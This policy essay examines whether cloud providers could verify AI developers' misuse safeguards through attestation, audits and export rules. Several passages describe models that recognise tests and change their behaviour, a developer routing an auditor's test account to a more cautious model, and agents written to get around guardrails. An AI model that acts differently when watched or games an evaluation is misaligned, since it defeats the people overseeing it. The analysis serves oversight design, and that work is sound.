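The usual reply to privacy objections is that providers already have most of the data. Heim and Egan argue that controls on cloud computing need no privacy trade-off, since providers already record usage for billing. Their companion paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), proposes limiting identity checks to customers above a high compute threshold, which would exempt ordinary cloud users. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals,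 while frontier training involves a few large companies. They reject giving providers direct access to customers' code and data, and suggest that providers might report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

This reply is convincing for names and chip-hours. It is weaker for a pooled database, because data that a customer gave one company for billing would go to a regulator or other companies for a different purpose. Detailed measurements from inside a machine are even more sensitive, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some could expose details of the customer's data.

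The reply doesn't work for hosted-model services, where the records include what people typed. Those people may have asked about an illness or a legal dispute, and privacy law does protect them as individuals. A government order to monitor them would also raise constitutional questions. The host can reduce the intrusion by screening every request with software and letting staff read only those it flags, but then nobody will look at the dangerous requests the software misses.

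## Which misuse safeguards could a compute provider verify?

Amazon can tell from power and network readings that Cedar has started serving a model, but not what safeguards the model has. Suppose Cedar claims that a classifier screens every request for help with pathogens. Amazon would need to know whether the classifier exists, whether it is running on the machines that answer Cedar's users, and whether it works. These questions need separate checks, because a classifier running on the right machines may still miss half of the requests it should catch.

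Company documents are weak evidence even that a safeguard exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. The *Second key update* from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the companies' safety commitments are difficult to verify from outside.

Isabella Duan and colleagues group current safeguards into five practices in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Two of them, filtering the training data and training the model further afterwards, change the model itself. Monitoring and access control protect the service around the model, and evaluation before deployment helps developers decide whether to release it. A compute provider would also care about a sixth practice, protecting the model's weights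 from theft.

### Safeguards inside the model

A developer filters training data by scoring documents for dangerous content and leaving out the worst. The model is then never trained on, for example, the methods section of a paper on making a virus spread more easily. Recent research suggests that this can build strong safeguards into a model, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use safety techniques, explains that a model can't produce information missing from its original training unless someone supplies it later, through more training or in the prompt. It adds that only a well-resourced organisation could retrain the model from scratch.

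To verify that a developer filtered its training data, a compute provider would need the filter's code, a record of what it removed and proof that the developer trained on the filtered data. Amazon has none of this when it rents out raw capacity. The check also has to happen during training, because tests on the finished model can show gaps in its knowledge but nobody can recover a list of its training documents from the weights.

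A weak filter could pass a careful inspection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes filtering as deceptively difficult, partly because filters make errors and internet text comes in many languages. Suppose a collection of ten billion documents contains 200,000 dangerous ones, and the filter catches 99% of them, leaving 2,000. An inspector who read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one. Cedar could also filter honestly and then give the model a search tool that finds the removed documents online.

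Refusal training is much easier to check because it shows in the model's behavior. Even if Amazon only rents Cedar the chips, it could open an ordinary Cedar account and send the model harmful test requests. Amazon couldn't tell whether the model had refused or a classifier had blocked the answer, but this makes little difference to the public. Amazon would naturally run the check when Cedar starts serving the model, though an auditor with access could do it earlier.

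Cedar's model could pass Amazon's test by refusing harmful requests in familiar wordings, yet still answer the same requests in unusual ones. Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). Cedar could also recognise Amazon's test account and send its requests to a more cautious version of the model.

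### Safeguards around the model

Monitoring usually combines a classifier with other software that looks for suspicious patterns across an account's history, and staff investigate what the software finds. As evidence, a compute provider could examine the server configuration, which should send every request through the classifier, and records of what the classifier blocked and what staff did next.

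In a hosted-model service, Amazon can run a classifier itself. When it rents out raw capacity, it can only send test requests and see which ones are blocked. It would have to keep testing for as long as Cedar serves the model, because these controls are easy to change. Cedar might set the classifier to block only when it is almost certain of harm. It might also screen its chat app but not its API, or send alerts to a queue that nobody reads.

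Under access control, a hospital's security team might get help finding software flaws after proving who they are, while an anonymous user would not. Amazon could use Cedar's account rules and records of identity checks as evidence. It could also test the rules on the live service by trying to open an account under an invented name. In Amazon's own hosted service, Amazon would do the identity checks itself. But strict checks at sign-up achieve little if an approved customer resells its access or someone steals the hospital's password.

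To protect the weights, a developer encrypts them, limits which employees can copy them and restricts how much data can leave the system. The compute provider already has much of the evidence needed to check these measures, since it runs the buildings, hardware and networks. Its checks should begin when the developer first saves a usable version of the weights during training and continue for as long as the model is in use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that protection has to extend from the incoming prompt through the weights in chip memory to the delivered answer. Even if Amazon did its part perfectly, it might not know about a second copy on a poorly guarded server in Cedar's office.

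### Evaluation before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can test which dangerous tasks it helps with and try to break its safeguards. Safeguard tests have become more important. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how AI companies used to argue that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, but by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. A capability test can't show that such a model is safe to release, so the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards.

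The evidence would be the test results, the logs behind them and the identity of the exact model tested. Some developers have begun to present such evidence in structured documents modelled on other industries' safety cases, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon could already ask for such a document between training and release. But it couldn't tell whether anyone had run the tests, or whether the model on its chips was the one they tested. Cedar could choose easy questions, make little effort to break its own classifier, or test a cautious version and serve a different one.

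### How attestation shows what is running

Confidential computing could rule out that last trick. It runs software in a sealed part of a computer, where the hardware encrypts the memory so the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which software it loaded, called an attestation. Cloud customers mostly use confidential computing to keep secrets from their provider. To check a safeguard condition, the provider would use it to learn a few facts about the customer without seeing those secrets, as Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024.

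For Cedar's model on Amazon's machines, the process could work like this:

1. An auditor reads the program that will serve the model and confirms that every request and answer goes through the classifier. The auditor then records a hash of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It does the same for the classifier and for the weights it tested.
2. Amazon starts a machine in confidential mode. As the program loads, the hardware computes its hash and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
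3. Cedar checks the signed hash and sends its encrypted weights to the machine. The program decrypts them inside the sealed area, computes their hash and stops if it differs from the auditor's.
4. Amazon checks the signature with the hardware maker's public certificate and compares the hashes with the auditor's list. If they match, it lets the machine accept users.

Amazon then knows that the approved program is running the tested weights behind the approved classifier, without having seen the weights or any prompt. Working systems already do parts of this. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the startup program compares the downloaded weights with fixed hashes before loading the model. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) links each answer to the hashes of the model and the private inputs, and to the developer's standing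 instructions. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a commercial Microsoft service publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved.

Attestation covers only the machines that take part, so Cedar could serve most users from 1,000 attested machines and its riskiest customers from 50 unattested ones. Amazon could require attestation from every rented machine that serves outside users and use workload classification to help find any that Cedar left out, but it could do nothing about machines that Cedar rents from Oracle.

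Updates cause a more practical problem. A developer may need to retrain its classifier within days when users find a way around it, and every new version has a new hash. If the auditor takes a month to approve each version, the condition leaves a known weakness unfixed for that month. The auditor could instead approve the developer's process for making changes and check a sample of them afterwards, but then Amazon would have proof only that the software came from an approved process.

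The reliability of verification also depends on who has physical access to the hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that hardware makers have favoured designs with very low overhead, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attack. This is tolerable when Cedar rents from Amazon, because Amazon controls the machine and wants the check to be accurate. But when Google or SpaceX serves a model from its own building, the company being inspected controls the machine and could tamper with it.

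The table summarises the results for a provider that rents out raw capacity.

| Safeguard | When to check | What the provider can check today | What attestation could add | How a weak version could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | During training | Nothing useful | Proof that a named filter processed the data | The filter misses some documents, or a search tool brings them back |
| Refusal training | At serving | Refusals of its own test requests | Proof that the tested weights are running | The model refuses only familiar wordings |
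| Monitoring | At serving, continuously | Whether its test requests are blocked | Proof that requests pass through a named classifier | The classifier rarely blocks, or nobody reads its alerts |
| Access control | At serving, continuously | Whether a false identity gets an account | Proof that the server applies the stated rules | Customers resell access or lose their passwords |
| Evaluation | Between training and serving | Whether a report exists | Proof that a named test on these weights gave this result | The test is too easy |
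| Weight protection | From the first saved weights onwards | Its own buildings, hardware and networks | Proof that approved software handles the weights | A second copy sits somewhere less secure |

### What the prototypes cost

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system for the evaluation row. The auditor loads encrypted test questions into the sealed environment, and the developer loads an encrypted model. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed result that identifies the model and the test by their hashes, so neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. When the developer later serves the model in the same kind of environment, the software stops if the weights don't match the hash in the published result.

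Their prototype slowly ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Producing 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same processors without the sealed environment and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The sealed environment roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap came from using general-purpose processors. The researchers expected a version on suitable AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

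*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a way to prove that a safeguard is running. The researchers put a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's inputs and outputs, inside a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud. Each answer came with a signed proof that the guardrail had run. When the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the proof or the answer, verification caught the change every time. Response times rose by 34% on average, and each proof added about a tenth of a second.

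Their machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical unprotected machine that could run the agent, but this would be negligible compared with the cost of the chips that run a frontier model. A more serious limit is that the language models ran elsewhere and the sealed program called them over the internet, so the proof covered the program but not the models.

A frontier developer would have to run the whole model in confidential mode, and recent measurements on AI chips suggest that the cost depends heavily on the hardware and software:

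- Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, got 45–70% more output from an Nvidia H100 without confidential mode. They kept swapping models in and out of memory, which is an unfavourable case because the machine has to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loads.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, kept one model loaded. The chip produced 18–21% more text without confidential mode, which means that turning it on cost about 15–17% of the output.
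- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used newer B200 chips and lost only 1–3% of inference output after tuning the software. Standard software lost 30–40% in some setups. Training on eight chips lost 10–13%.

AI chips calculate at almost full speed in confidential mode. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured 99.8% of normal speed for the main type of calculation on a newer Nvidia chip, and found that the slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, training slowed more than inference because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data with each other during training.

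If a developer uses a million H100-equivalents for inference, a 3% loss would be like losing 30,000 of them, and a 15% loss like losing 150,000. A developer could probably absorb the smaller loss, but the 3% figure comes from Confidential.ai, a company that works on confidential computing, and from a single machine with eight chips. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, which any frontier training run needs, or test whether the protection withstands an attack. All the AI chips in these measurements were Nvidia's, but Anthropic also relies heavily on Amazon's own chips.

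### When a safeguard is running but doesn't work

The guardrail experiment also shows that proving a guardrail ran doesn't prove the result is safe. One of the guardrails, an open classifier for harmful text called Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples in Jin and colleagues' tests. A user could therefore have received a valid proof that the guardrail had run on a request it should have blocked. The researchers warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study a public guardrail and write an agent that gets around it.

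Someone has to attack a safeguard to find out whether it works. Suppose an auditor sends Cedar's model 300 harmful requests, chosen independently from a large and varied set, and none succeeds. If such requests succeed at a true rate of *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1% and lower when *p* is higher. The auditor can therefore report with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such requests would succeed.

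Under that bound, if people sent Cedar 10,000 requests like the ones in the test, up to about 100 could still succeed. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 failed requests in a row. The bound also holds only if the requests are independent. If the 300 are ten questions, each in 30 slightly different wordings, the auditor may learn little more from them than from ten separate requests, and ten failures give an upper bound of about 26%.

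The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. A real attacker who is refused changes the approach and tries again. At a fixed 1% success rate, someone with ten independent attempts would get through about 10% of the time. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. An attacker may also discover a method that works on nearly every harmful request, after which the 1% figure would no longer apply.

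FAR.AI measured the cost of breaking the safeguards, which is more informative about attackers who adapt. A better team might still break them the next day for far less, so the measured cost isn't a guaranteed minimum.

### Should the provider inspect, or check a certificate?

Amazon could test Cedar's safeguards itself, or an outside auditor or government institute could test them and issue a certificate for Amazon to check. Heim and colleagues list checking a deployed model's licence or certificate as one of the jobs a provider could do.

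The best argument for inspection by the provider is that the provider can test safeguards at any time. A certificate issued in March doesn't cover a trick discovered in June, but Amazon could add the trick to its test requests the same evening and cut Cedar off if the trick worked. Large cloud companies also employ good security engineers. They already screen requests in their hosted services, so this approach would need fewer new systems.

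But the provider may have strong reasons to reach a particular conclusion, as Oracle would with OpenAI and SpaceX with Anthropic. Few cloud companies have specialists who can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a pathogen. If each provider sets its own test, Cedar can rent from the most lenient one.

With a certificate, one set of tests counts at every provider, and the developer shows its secrets to only one outside body, which can employ biologists. Amazon would only have to compare the hashes from its machines with those on the certificate, which leaves little room for favouritism. In a survey of experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62–87% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce the risk, and 98% considered such audits technically feasible.

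The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The paper also describes how a program that both sides have approved could let an inspector question a model without access to individual weights.

No institution in the UK yet has the authority to do this routinely. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK lacks independent verification of safety claims and that the Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee it access to models before release. A private auditor that the developer chooses and pays would have a conflict of interest much like Oracle's. Certificates can also go out of date quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier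 AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, 2026) argues that embedded assessments can examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices in more depth. Such assessments might help with the slow approval of new classifiers.

The certificate seems the better basis for a condition on access to compute, because deciding whether a safeguard works takes judgement, and the provider is badly placed to judge its own customer. The provider is well placed to check that the certified version is running, since it only has to match hashes. It could also send test requests between audits and tell the auditor about any that get past the safeguards.

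### A realistic minimum

A minimum should include only safeguards that somebody outside the developer can check, and four meet that test reasonably well:

- Protection of the weights, with the provider responsible for its own buildings, hardware and networks, and the auditor for the developer's other copies.
- A classifier for biological and cyber misuse on every route by which outside users reach the model.
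- Identity checks for customers who want functions that the developer blocks for everyone else.
- A recent independent evaluation in which skilled attackers could adapt, with a certificate that names the exact weights and classifier and has an expiry date.

Refusal training doesn't need a separate entry, because attackers in the evaluation already have to get past it. Data filtering should probably stay out of the minimum for now. It may be one of the most durable safeguards, especially for a model whose weights later become public, but a requirement that nobody can check would mostly burden the developers that are honest about it. An auditor could still credit its results by testing whether the finished model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

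A provider could apply a rough version of this minimum today. It can secure its own sites, ask for an independent test report and include in the contract a right to send the model test requests. Until attestation works across the many connected machines that a frontier service uses, the provider would have to rely on the developer's word that the model in the report is the one running on its chips.

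## What conditions do governments already attach to chips and cloud capacity?

Governments already attach conditions to chips and, more recently, to rented computing power, and they could add minimum safeguards against misuse to them. Most of the current conditions concern who the customer is or where the chips are. None of the US rules described below requires a developer to maintain such safeguards in return for compute.

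| Measure | Status | Who the customer is | Where the chips are | How the model is safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal for cloud identity checks, January 2024 | Unfinished when Biden left office | Yes, if foreign | No | Reporting only |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Yes | No | A separate duty on developers |
| Senate proposals led by Mitt Romney, 2024 | Not enacted | Yes | No | A separate duty on developers |
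| Microsoft's agreement with G42, 2024 | Binding on the companies | Yes | Yes | A general commitment to responsible AI |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rescinded, never enforced | Yes | Yes | Protection of weights only |
| Rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | Final rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote Access Rule, November 2026 | In force | Yes | Yes, outside the US | No |

### Proposals to make cloud companies check their customers

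In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Amazon, for example, would have had to verify a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and ultimate owner. If the customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, Amazon would also have had to report the training run to Commerce, including how the customer protected the model's weights. Commerce could then have restricted or barred particular customers.

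The question about weights concerned a safeguard, but Amazon would only have had to report the answer to Commerce. It could have kept supplying a developer that protected its weights poorly until Commerce intervened, and the proposal didn't cover American developers. Commerce hadn't finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the training reports, but he left in place the 2021 order that was the basis for the identity checks.

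California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers too. It applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, generally one above 10²⁶ operations, the operator would have had to do several things:

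- find out who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the capacity for
- assess whether it intended to train such a model
- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that their largest models didn't enable mass-casualty weapons or very damaging cyberattacks. If Cedar neglected that duty, the attorney general could have sued it. But the cluster operator would have had no duty to inspect Cedar's safeguards, or to use its shutdown switch if they were weak. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, regulates developers and leaves out the duties on cluster operators.

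Two Senate proposals in 2024 would have put compute and safeguards under one authority. In April Mitt Romney and three other senators published a framework limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Firms that sold or rented large amounts of AI hardware would have had to report large purchases and vet their customers. Developers of the largest models would have needed safeguards against the four threats and a licence before release. In December Romney and his colleagues introduced a similar bill, with a new review office inside the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

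An office that knew who had the compute and judged the safeguards would have been well placed to enforce a safeguard condition. However, the framework required the licence for releasing a model. A developer without a licence would have broken the law by releasing its model, but Oracle could still have rented the developer the chips.

### Conditions on chips sent abroad

In April 2024, Microsoft accepted a broader set of conditions when it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose past ties to Chinese suppliers had worried US officials. The two companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. They said it would govern their compliance with rules on trade, security and responsible AI. Reuters reported that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration if G42 broke its promises.

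This agreement is the closest existing example of a safeguard condition, because Microsoft agreed to supply advanced computing on terms that covered responsible AI. But the companies didn't publish the full terms, so "responsible AI" could mean a tested classifier for requests about pathogens or just a set of principles. To enforce the terms, Microsoft would also have to penalise a company it partly owns, a conflict of interest similar to Amazon's with Anthropic.

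Later that year the US government created a more general scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, let data-centre operators abroad apply for Data Center Validated End User status. Suppliers could then send advanced chips to approved operators without applying for a licence each time. According to BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the aim was to build trusted networks for the responsible use of these chips.

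The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, expanded the scheme into a worldwide system of controls on advanced chips in Biden's last week in office. Eighteen close allies could get the chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, mostly couldn't get them.

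Export rules measure these limits in total processing performance, or TPP, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The Diffusion Rule let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. An operator that wanted far more could apply for validated status.

Validated operators had to meet conditions on security and human rights and have no military ties. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, an operator based in an allied country could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the approved countries. Some operators also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

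Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to those willing to accept "safety and security mitigations". The conditions dealt mainly with theft and the diversion of chips to unauthorised users, rather than with AI misuse. A validated data centre could have met them while hosting a model that helped anyone who asked how to make a pathogen.

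The Diffusion Rule also introduced a control on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights for anyone to download. If Cedar had trained such a model and kept it closed-weight, it might have needed a licence to copy the weights to a server in Brazil.

Weight protection is part of the realistic minimum, so the control addressed one misuse safeguard. But it limited only where the weights could go. Cedar could have kept them in Texas, switched off its classifier and sold access to the model without breaking the rule.

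Companies never had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave them 120 days to comply with most of it and a year to meet a few security conditions on data centres. According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS began rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, and told its officials not to enforce it.

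### Selling chips to China on conditions

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security generally presumed that it would refuse applications to sell advanced chips to China and Macau. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, if the exporter and the buyer meet certain conditions.

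Several of these conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay their orders or take factory capacity away from them. Total shipments of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to US customers.

Other conditions continue after the chips arrive. According to the Federal Register, the Chinese buyer must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and must show that its security procedures are sufficient. An independent laboratory tests each shipment of chips before it leaves the US, but doesn't test the models that will run on them.

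Under this rule, an export licence can impose continuing duties on a data centre, even one in China. BIS could in principle require a misuse classifier in the same way. The published conditions don't include one, so a Chinese developer could comply with all of them and still serve a model without safeguards.

### How the Remote Access Rule works

US export rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that they used data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The Remote Access Rule is meant to stop them from renting large amounts of this capacity.

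The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects public comments for 60 days. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the drafting.

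The new control applies to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (China, Russia, Iran and 19 others). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to these companies.

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. Before shipping them, it would have to work through several questions:

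1. The server maker asks the data centre who its customers are and how it checks them. It must be able to give BIS this information.
2. The checks have to cover ownership. If a customer is registered in Singapore but a company in Beijing controls it, that customer may count towards the limit.
3. The checks also have to cover work done for someone else. If an independent Singaporean firm rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one, its capacity may count too.
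4. The server maker adds up the computing power going to all these customers. If the total is above 12 million TPP, it needs a licence.
5. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the server maker knows about a prohibited use. It can't ship without a licence until it has resolved the doubt.

The server maker must also warn the data centre that a later change of customers may need approval. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the control can apply to chips already installed. If the Japanese data centre starts with only local customers but later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change.

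The presumption in the fifth step removes much of the incentive for a landlord like Oracle not to ask. A seller that has no information from the data centre is in much the same position as one that has received a bad answer. A safeguard condition could work the same way, requiring a provider without a valid safety certificate from Cedar to assume that Cedar didn't qualify.

These checks may be hard to carry out at first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to the information they now need about their customers' customers. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The firm adds that it is somewhat unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this period.

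BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. It can also tell a specific company that a specific transaction needs a licence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This comes close to letting BIS refuse Cedar by name, but under this control BIS can use the power only when it sees an unacceptable risk that chips will serve the restricted customers.

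### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). The limit of 12 million TPP is just under 758 times that, so 758 H100s are enough to exceed it.

National Law Review (2026) makes the same calculation for newer hardware. It takes 334 Nvidia B200 chips, or four Nvidia GB300 racks, to exceed the limit. Chips keep improving but the limit is fixed, so it will cover smaller and smaller installations unless BIS raises it.

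A frontier developer would have little use for 758 H100s in training, because at 40% utilisation the chips would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. But if one running copy of a model needs a few dozen chips, 758 could run perhaps 20 copies at once, enough for a modest commercial service. The limit therefore affects inference as well as training, and BIS says it wants to control computing power that can do either.

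The limit applies to the size of the installation, not the total work it does, so a customer can't avoid it by using a large cluster for only a week, even though that might keep a training run below 10²⁶ operations. Spreading the job over several connected sites doesn't avoid the limit either, because the rule counts "linked data centers" as one if they share computing resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the link can be digital or physical.

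The rule may still let a customer avoid the limit by splitting its work among separate companies. Suppose a Chinese firm rents 700 H100s from each of five data centres run by unrelated companies. It would have 3,500 in total, but each data centre would be below the limit if it had no other restricted customers, and the pattern would be visible only in their pooled records. The firm couldn't easily use all 3,500 for one training run without linking the sites, but it could run separate copies of a finished model at each.

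BIS also relies on an older control that can cover smaller installations. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China or another embargoed country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud company operating abroad. It now says the phrase has always covered a customer that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a Chinese company rented 400 of a data centre's 600 H100s, the older control would apply even though the total would be below 12 million TPP.

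BIS is telling companies that read its rules more narrowly to report their past violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed. The restricted customers can't use the chips for anything else, and someone has to file a report with BIS. According to Greenberg Traurig, a system that also generates new text, images or software doesn't qualify. A video app could use the exception to choose the next clip, but not to run a chatbot that recommends clips.

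This exception is the only part of the data-centre control that depends on what the chips are doing. Eligibility is difficult to check, because a data centre that rents out raw capacity may have to rely on the customer's claim that a cluster only ranks videos. If BIS can accept a filing about the type of software, it could presumably accept one about a safety certificate, but someone would have to verify either filing.

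The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip installed in Virginia hasn't been exported. The rule wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting 50,000 H100s there, though other laws might. The 2024 proposal for cloud identity checks would have required the provider to identify the customer.

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips under US export law without having to treat it as a movement of hardware. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it also needed Senate approval. The bill concerns foreign access to US technology, so it wouldn't by itself make supply conditional on safeguards against misuse.

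The Remote Access Rule also removes most of what was left of the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight reports that the new rule deletes the control on model weights, the related rule for weights produced abroad with US technology, and the validated status for data centres. The general validated end user programme remains. Removing the weight control had little immediate effect because nobody had enforced it, but BIS no longer has an existing control on closed frontier weights to use.

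Under the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips are too likely to be diverted from there. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also tightens the checks foundries must make on companies whose chips they manufacture. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

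BIS's reasons for the rule overlap with the reasons for misuse safeguards. In the preamble, BIS cites the risks of more effective weapons of mass destruction and disruptive cyberattacks. But the rule is meant to prevent them by keeping computing power away from companies in certain countries. If Cedar is a Canadian company with no Chinese owners or customers, the new data-centre control doesn't apply to it, even if it rents 50,000 H100s in Japan to run a model with no classifier. A Chinese developer would need a licence for 758 H100s, even if it had excellent safeguards.

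### Duties in the EU, UK and China

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for frontier models on the companies that develop them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft, which includes securing the infrastructure it runs on. The European Commission can fine the developer or require it to restrict or withdraw the model. These provisions don't require a company that only rents out the chips to stop supplying a developer whose safeguards are weak. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud and data-centre companies to protect their own systems from cyberattacks.

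The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act for frontier models. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations require larger cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks to their own services. A cloud company could comply fully and still host a model that helps its users attack hospitals.

China imposes more direct duties on companies that offer generative AI to the public. Under its 2023 interim measures, they must deal with illegal content and report it, and some must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Alibaba has these duties when it offers its own chatbot, but the measures don't require it to inspect the safeguards of every developer that rents its chips. The duties also cover political content unrelated to biological or cyber misuse, so passing the Chinese assessment wouldn't show that a model met the minimum proposed here.

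In all three places, the law could still affect compute indirectly. If the Commission ordered Cedar to withdraw its model, a European host would have an obvious reason to stop serving it. But the Commission would have to act against Cedar first, and the host wouldn't need to check Cedar's safeguards before renting it the chips.

### Could a safeguard condition exist out of public view?

The published US export rules contain many parts that a safeguard condition would need. They require suppliers to ask about distant customers, impose duties that continue after delivery and let BIS refuse a licence. But neither these rules nor the main EU, UK and Chinese laws described above make the supply of compute depend on whether a model refuses dangerous requests or has a working misuse classifier.

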